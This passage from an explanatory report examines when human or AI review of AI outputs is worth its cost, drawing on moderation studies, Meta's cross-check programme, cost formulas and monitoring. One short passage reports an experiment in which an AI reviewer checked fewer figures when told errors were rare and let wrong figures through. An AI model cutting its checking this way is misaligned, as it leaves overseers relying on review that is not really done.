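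The effect of a wrong AI suggestion on accuracy also depended on the type of error. Near misses, such as suggesting the law against inciting crime instead of the law against inciting hatred, reduced accuracy the most. Suggestions that were too broad reduced it less, and those unrelated to the post reduced it the least. The arguments helped more with near misses than with unrelated suggestions. Tests that give moderators planted errors should therefore include near misses.

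In both groups, most people who received an overbroad suggestion chose a severe action, such as removing the post. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Sekwenz and colleagues call these choices over-removal, but they were probably not mistakes, because all the posts in this comparison were illegal and the AI had only chosen the wrong law. Measuring wrongful removal would require lawful posts that the AI called illegal. The researchers also excluded 39 of the 489 people they recruited, because of technical problems or because they had reported harmless posts, so the study provides little evidence about false reports.

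The main accuracy tests compared the two kinds of AI help with each other, not with the group that had none. They show that the form of the help matters when the AI is wrong, but they don't show whether people would do better without AI help. The quality of people's reasons did not differ reliably among the three groups.

### Moderators and language models

Studies of human moderators more often compare people with AI than test the two together. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) examined brand safety, the practice of keeping adverts away from unsuitable content. Professional reviewers were more accurate than the language models, especially on complicated cases. Among the models, Google's Gemini versions caught more unsuitable content, while OpenAI's GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms. The study suggests using AI as a first filter and people as a second check, but it measured their accuracy separately,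 so its results can't establish that this would work. Models have improved considerably since then, so people may no longer be more accurate.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a combination of human and automated moderation. It tested several specialised classifiers and the language model GPT-5.1. In every language, full automation would either have removed many harmless posts or missed much of the hate speech. But the classifiers were good at ranking hateful posts near the top, so the researchers simulated moderators working down a list ranked by both predicted hatefulness and the attention each post received in its first ten minutes.

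About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent a large share of the exposure to hateful posts in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many. These estimates are useful for planning staff numbers, but they depend on assumptions about how moderators perform, and they measure exposure, not severity. A threat seen only by its target could be far down a list ordered by exposure.

Another approach is to let the AI's uncertainty decide which posts people see. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model to predict, from a language model's output, when its moderation decision is likely to be wrong. It argues that the usual measures of uncertainty ignore how much a wrong decision costs. A simple rule would send a post to a person whenever

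chance of error × harm of that error > cost of a review

If a review costs the equivalent of 1 unit of harm and a mistake about spam does 20 units, this rule calls for review when the chance of error is at least 5%. If missing a threat does 2,000 units of harm, a 0.05% chance is enough. A platform that used the same cut-off for both would either waste reviews on spam or miss threats. The rule assumes that the moderator would correct the error, so a real system should also allow for errors that moderators miss or introduce.

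In an earlier experiment, people decided in advance when to trust the AI. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, asked 240 online workers to choose keywords for a system that detects toxic comments. The system would act on a comment only if it contained a chosen keyword and the model judged it toxic. Even "you" worked well as a keyword for Wikipedia comments, because the model could distinguish personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

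Adding the workers' keywords to the model raised precision on both Wikipedia and Reddit comments. The combination also did better than keywords without a model on Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, but not on Reddit comments, which resembled it less. Lai and colleagues did not measure recall, because they assumed that moderators would ignore comments without a keyword. A worker could therefore achieve high precision by choosing a few rare insults as keywords, while missing nearly everything else. Pay didn't depend on severity either, since the bonus for a correct report equalled the penalty for a mistaken one.

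### Cross-check and the prevention of wrongful removals

Meta's *cross-check* programme uses extra human review to prevent a rare and serious error, the wrongful removal of an important post. Meta usually acts as soon as software or a moderator classifies a post as breaking its rules, but cross-check delays action while more people review the post. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, the programme began in 2013 and now has two parts. Accounts on special lists, such as those of politicians, journalists and valuable advertisers, receive extra review whenever Meta flags their posts. For everyone else, a ranking system selects posts using factors such as the likelihood of a mistake, the post's expected reach and the severity of the penalty.

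At the time of the Oversight Board's opinion, a post from a listed account could receive up to four further reviews after the first decision, and it stayed up if any reviewer found no violation. This protects harmless posts but also makes harmful ones more likely to stay up. If each reviewer were independently wrong about 10% of posts, then after two further reviews Meta would remove only 1% of the harmless posts it had first marked for removal, but it would leave up 19% of the violating ones. After four further reviews, these figures would be 0.01% and 34%.

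Meta judged its cross-check programme by the *overturn rate*, the share of posts that the extra review found harmless. For listed accounts, this ranged from 30% to 90% over different periods. A high rate could mean that reviewers prevented many wrongful removals or were too lenient. For example, if each post had two reviews, each with a 10% error rate, and either could clear it, about 88 of every 90 reversals would be right at an overturn rate of 90%. At 30%, only about 14 of every 30 would be right, so review would introduce more errors than it corrected. The real error rates are unknown, and the Oversight Board found no sign that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

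For posts chosen by the ranking system, the overturn rate was about 80% in early 2022 and 70% that spring. The system selects likely mistakes, so these rates don't mean that most of Meta's removals are wrong. When nobody reviewed a selected post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision. Many of those removals were probably wrong too, though perhaps a smaller share, since reviewers gave priority to the highest-ranked posts.

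A correct final decision can still come too late to prevent harm. Posts from listed accounts waited more than five days on average for a decision, about 12 days in the United States, and 222 days in one case. The posts stayed up during that time, and Meta told the Board that most views happen when a post is new. The Board cites a press report that a Brazilian football star posted intimate images of someone without consent, and that the images received 56 million views before Meta removed them. A comparison of final decisions would count this case as a success because Meta did remove the images. The loss should therefore include the harm done while a post waits for review.

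Meta's own interests also partly determined which mistakes the programme treated as serious. A review system that works well by the company's measure of harm can therefore still work poorly by the public's. When deciding whether to list an account, Meta considered how senior the managers were who would have to deal with a wrongful removal. The United States and Canada accounted for 42% of the reviewed posts from listed accounts but only 9% of Facebook's monthly users.

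### What has changed since 2022

Meta agreed to clear the backlog for listed accounts. It said it already removed some extremely severe posts while they awaited review and would continue to do so. It refused to publish how many views violating posts receive during the delay. It promised an annual report on cross-check but would not commit to particular measures.

The number of US accounts, groups and pages on the lists apparently grew from 13,500 in November 2020 to more than 799,000 in August 2025, according to evidence from a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025*). In a recorded interview under oath, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could not say whether the company had adopted the Board's recommendations.

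The 59-fold increase may be misleading because the 2020 US count may have been narrower than later counts. Meta counted about 660,000 listed users and entities worldwide in October 2021, and the Board later reported that 20% of those listed were in the United States and Canada. That suggests roughly 130,000 in the two countries, nearly ten times the US figure from a year earlier. Measured from 130,000, the increase would still be about sixfold. None of these numbers shows whether the reviews have become more accurate.

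### Which posts moderators see first

Meta ranks its rules by how much harm a violation could cause, so suspected hate speech, for example, goes ahead of suspected spam in the cross-check queue for listed accounts. The target time for the first extra review ranged from 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. Outside cross-check, Meta also gives priority to severe and fast-spreading posts. It can send a post to several moderators and accept the majority's decision, and it requires more reviews for posts that have many views or could do more harm.

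This is a sensible way to use limited time, but a post's priority depends on which rule it appears to break at first review. If software mistakes a death threat for spam, reviewers may reach it after much less harmful posts. The near misses in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues show how easily people accept a plausible but wrong category. Posts that break the same rule can also differ greatly in harm, since one rule can cover both a crude insult and a call to attack a neighbourhood.

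The priorities may work even less well for wrongful removals. A bystander's video of a war crime might be expected to reach few people and come from an account unknown to Meta. The Board worried that journalists and human rights defenders, who are often most at risk of wrongful removal, were the least likely to be on the lists. Meta could test this by asking experts to grade the harm of a sample of wrongful removals, then checking how many the ranking system had selected for review.

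### The figures nobody publishes

The prevalence, appeal and cross-check figures all come from platforms. Even the Oversight Board depended on Meta for data, and Meta fully answered only 58 of the Board's 74 questions. Outside researchers can judge public posts, as they did for Bluesky, but they can't see what the software decided before a moderator changed it.

No platform seems to publish the number of rescues per thousand reviews or of severe errors that moderators introduce. Without these figures, it is impossible to tell how much protection a platform loses when it replaces moderators with AI. This matters now because Meta began deploying more advanced AI for enforcement in 2026, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that the Oversight Board has raised "serious questions" about due process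 when Meta bans accounts. Complaints about wrongful bans show that errors occur, but not whether human moderators would have made fewer.

A platform could test whether its moderators improve on its software's decisions with a blind comparison of the software's original decisions and the moderators' final ones. It would count the errors moderators corrected and the errors they introduced, separately for harmful posts left up and harmless posts removed. It would also need a sample of posts that no moderator saw, since the worst errors may never have reached the review queue.

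## Deciding which review to keep

Once the evaluator has measured how review changes the mean loss and the severe-error rate, the organisation has to decide whether the change is worth the reviewer's time. To decide, it needs to put a price on both harm and review.

### The net value of a review

For a batch of outputs:

net value per output = (harm removed by rescues − harm from reviewer-made errors + value of small corrections) / number of outputs − cost of reviewing one output

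Suppose each point of loss in the running example costs $5. A severe error then costs $500, an ordinary one costs $25, and each of Reviewer A's small corrections is worth $5. A rescue is worth $475, because it turns a severe error into an ordinary one. Each review takes two minutes, and the reviewer's time costs $1 a minute.

| Per output | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed by rescues | $0 | $3.80 | $3.80 |
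| Harm from reviewer-made errors | $0 | $0 | −$1.90 |
| Value of small corrections | $4.95 | $0 | $0 |
| Cost of reviewing | −$2.00 | −$2.00 | −$2.00 |
| Net value | $2.95 | $1.80 | −$0.10 |
| Net value if a severe error costs $2,000 | $2.95 | $13.80 | $5.90 |

At $500 per severe error, A is the best choice and C's review costs slightly more than it saves. B is better than A if a severe error costs more than about $644, so the organisation only needs to know whether the true cost is above or below that. It could also employ both A and B. They correct different outputs, so together they would be worth $4.75 per output after paying for both reviews.

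Some organisations will refuse to put a price on a severe error. They can still calculate the *cost per severe error averted*:

cost per severe error averted = total cost of review / (rescues − reviewer-made errors)

This cost is $250 for B and $500 for C, while A averts none. Dividing by rescues alone would make C look as cheap as B. Health economists judge treatments by a similar ratio, and *Counting the Bandages* applies it to AI by reporting how costly an error must be to change the decision. B's review is worth its cost if a severe error does at least $250 more harm than an ordinary one. The $250 figure is uncertain, because eight rescues in 1,000 outputs are compatible with a true rate of 3.5 to 15.7 per thousand. Even if B never breaks a sound output, the cost could be from about $130 to $580.

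The cost of review should include delays and time spent on disagreements. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, note that having two radiologists read each scan improves accuracy, but that US hospitals haven't widely adopted the practice because of doubts about its cost-effectiveness. Ferrario and colleagues also account for cost, by converting it into the same units as the gross complementarity gain and subtracting it. They suggest taking the conversion rate from an existing policy, a threshold already used in the field, or consultation with experts and the people affected.

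### Acting on the mean and the tail

If review improves both the mean and the tail, the organisation should keep it as long as it is worth more than it costs. The organisation should next check whether reviewer-made errors are cheap to prevent. If a second person checked C's 12 large changes at $2 each and caught all four reviewer-made errors, the net value of C's review would rise from −$0.10 to about $1.78 per output.

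If both get worse, the organisation should stop that form of review, after checking that the loss includes every harm the reviewers prevent. If the AI's own severe-error rate is unacceptable, the organisation will then need another safeguard or shouldn't use the AI for this work. The reviewers may still know something useful, as the demand planners did, and might do better if they flagged problems instead of rewriting outputs.

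When only the mean improves, as with A, the corrections may be worth buying, but the organisation still needs protection against severe errors. A worse tail is more worrying. If A also introduced severe errors into two sound outputs, the review would still have a positive net value if each severe error cost less than about $1,500. The evaluator should check how reliable that cost estimate is and whether anyone would accept more severe errors in exchange for a better mean. For financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes limits on critical errors that good performance elsewhere cannot offset. The upper end of the confidence interval has to meet the limit, so a small sample with no errors doesn't pass automatically.

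When review improves only the tail, the evaluator should weigh that improvement against its cost. The very cautious reviewer described earlier fixed all ten severe errors but left every output with a loss of 20, or $100. That review is worthwhile only if a severe error costs more than about $7,700. Before accepting or rejecting it, the evaluator should check that the improvement in the tail isn't due to luck. The organisation could then test whether the reviewer can still fix the severe errors without adding the delays and warnings, perhaps by changing an output only after finding a specific error.

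### Reviewing only the risky outputs

Suppose a risk score places eight of the AI's ten severe errors among 100 of the 1,000 outputs, and B catches 80% of the severe errors in either group:

| Outputs reviewed | Severe errors averted | Cost | Cost per severe error averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 100 | 6.4 | $200 | $31 |
| Other 900 | 1.6 | $1,800 | $1,125 |
| All 1,000 | 8 | $2,000 | $250 |

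The last 900 reviews achieve little, but the average of $250 does not show this. At $500 per severe error, reviewing only the riskiest 100 outputs has a net value of $2.84 per output produced, compared with $1.80 for reviewing everything. Lonkar's rule for a single output gives the same answer. Under that rule, review is worthwhile when the expected harm without it exceeds the cost of review plus the expected harm that remains afterwards.

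Reviewing everything may even be less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as an AI coding agent sends them more requests, and finds that safety peaks before the agent sends them everything. This result comes from a model, not a study of people. Even selective review can lower accuracy if the reviewer makes too many mistakes. In a simulation in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), accuracy was 92.7% without review, 91.3% with a reviewer who was right 90% of the time, and 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time.

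How much review an AI needs depends on how well it signals its own mistakes. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each system stated its confidence in each audit, and a person would review any audit below a chosen confidence level. The researchers chose the level using half the cases and tested it on the other half. Without review, GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 76% of final answers would be right required reviewing 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

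The difference arose because Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right and wrong answers better. The published figures imply that about 84% of its unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. But nobody carried out the reviews; Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right. They calculated that Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if reviewers got only 68% right, while GPT-5.4 would need 81%. The test also counted all failures equally. The method allows an additional limit on the tail average, which a hospital should use if some wrong audits are much more dangerous than others.

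### The simulation of food-benefit payments

SNAP, a US programme, helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the benefit costs. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated ways to check caseworkers' decisions before payment. Because caseworkers make the original decisions, the simulation concerns where to direct reviewers, not whether review improves an AI's outputs.

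In the first approach, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and reviewers search selected parts of each file. In the second, an AI flags specific discrepancies. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect from the file, that 80% of its flags are real, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged. A combined approach checks the flags first, in order of risk, and then searches cases without flags. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, these numbers fell below it:

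| Errors flagged / flagged errors corrected | AI flags alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 60% / 80% | 17 | 25 |
| 80% / 60% | 17 | 24 |

Risk scores alone were enough in 25 jurisdictions, but typically cost about seven times as much as the combined approach. If either the share of detectable errors that the AI flags or the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct falls from 80% to 60%, flags lead to the correction of 48% of detectable errors instead of 64%. Under the combined approach, the fall in reviewers' corrections leaves more errors uncorrected overall, because reviewers don't search a flagged case again. If the AI misses every error in a case, reviewers may still find one in the later search.

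The sevenfold saving depends partly on assuming that ordinary searches succeed only half the time. If they succeed 80% of the time, the saving falls to 2.8-fold. Nobody has yet shown that an AI can flag these errors as reliably as the simulation assumes. The payment error rate is also a kind of average over dollars, so a state could get below 6% while leaving the most harmful underpayments in place.

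### A second AI system as reviewer

A cheap AI reviewer can make human review no longer worth its cost. Suppose the AI reviewer costs five cents per output, fixes five of the ten severe errors and introduces no new errors. It averts each severe error for $10. If those five are among the eight that B would have caught, adding B afterwards averts only three more, at $667 each. If averting a severe error is worth $500, B's review would no longer be worth paying for, even though five severe errors remain after the AI review.

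How much a second AI helps depends on whether it catches different errors from the first. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a leading model from another developer found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model being a stronger reviewer rather than from it catching different errors.

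Shared errors are a serious limitation of relying on agreement between models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, shared more errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that nothing alerts anyone when two models agree on a wrong answer.

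People may be more useful for catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges of clinical notes were particularly poor at noticing missing information, and none of five kinds of remedy made them reliable. It contrasts this with the experiment on draft replies to patients, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The physicians still missed most errors of both kinds, so these results justify testing a human reviewer alongside the AI but don't show that one would help.

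The evaluator should also count corrections rather than warnings, because a flagged problem may never be fixed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 31% of them, something flagged a problem but no response removed it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often warnings lead to successful corrections.

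### When an old estimate expires

As the AI improves, review costs more for each severe error it averts. If the AI's severe-error rate fell from 1% to 0.1% and B still caught 80% of those errors, the cost per severe error averted would rise from $250 to $2,500. If each severe error costs $500, B's review costs more than it saves once the rate falls below about 0.53%.

B probably wouldn't keep catching 80%, since people miss more errors when errors are rare. Adding reviewers may not solve this because they can all develop the same bias, as *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains. If B's rescue rate fell to 50%, review would stop being worthwhile at a severe-error rate of 0.84%.

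Faster reviews may also be a bad sign. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief when told the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate than when told the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. People may respond differently, but an organisation that sees review times falling should test whether reviewers are still catching errors.

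Monitoring requires continually grading a random sample of outputs before and after review, including outputs that would otherwise skip review because of their risk score. Seeded errors can show whether reviewers' rescue rate is changing. To be 95% confident that the AI's severe-error rate is below 0.53%, the organisation would need about 570 randomly chosen outputs with no severe errors. If only the price of harm or of review changes, it can recalculate the net value from existing data. Chatrath and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation after a material change to the AI, its tools or the kind of cases it handles.

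### What a report of results should contain

A reader should be able to recalculate the decision with different prices. The report should therefore give:

- the AI version, the kind of outputs, the dates, and what would have happened without review
- who the reviewers were, what they could see and how long they took
- the severity scale, severe level and tail share, and when the evaluator fixed them
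- how the evaluator selected and weighted the cases
- the before-and-after table, with omissions and commissions separate
- the mean and a tail measure before and after review, with confidence intervals
- the cost of review, the prices used, and the price at which the decision changes
- the date or event that will trigger a new evaluation

Lonkar would also record cases that the reviewer couldn't resolve and passed to someone else. Without a separate count, these could be mistaken for rescues or misses.

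### When the law requires a person

Some organisations can't drop human review even if it has no net value. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions. There are good reasons for such rules besides reducing errors. Someone refused a loan may want to take their objection to a person who can change the decision, and a court may need to know who was responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this second aim as tracing a system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it.

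Even when a review is required, the evaluator can still measure it. A reviewer who approves everything within seconds provides little accountability. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The evaluator can test whether reviewers can explain their decisions and have the authority to overrule the AI, and whether valid objections change the outcome. These results belong beside the error measures, since a review could do well on one and badly on the other.

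The law may also let an organisation choose its form of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting individual outputs from monitoring the system over time and enforcing rules, and an organisation can compare permitted combinations of these. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to require complementarity, because organisations might then sacrifice reliability to pursue a narrow measure of relative accuracy. If C's review were the best that the law allowed, the organisation would be paying a net $0.10 per output, or $100 per thousand, for accountability and the right to object. Many organisations would consider that reasonable, but they should still try to prevent C's four reviewer-made errors.
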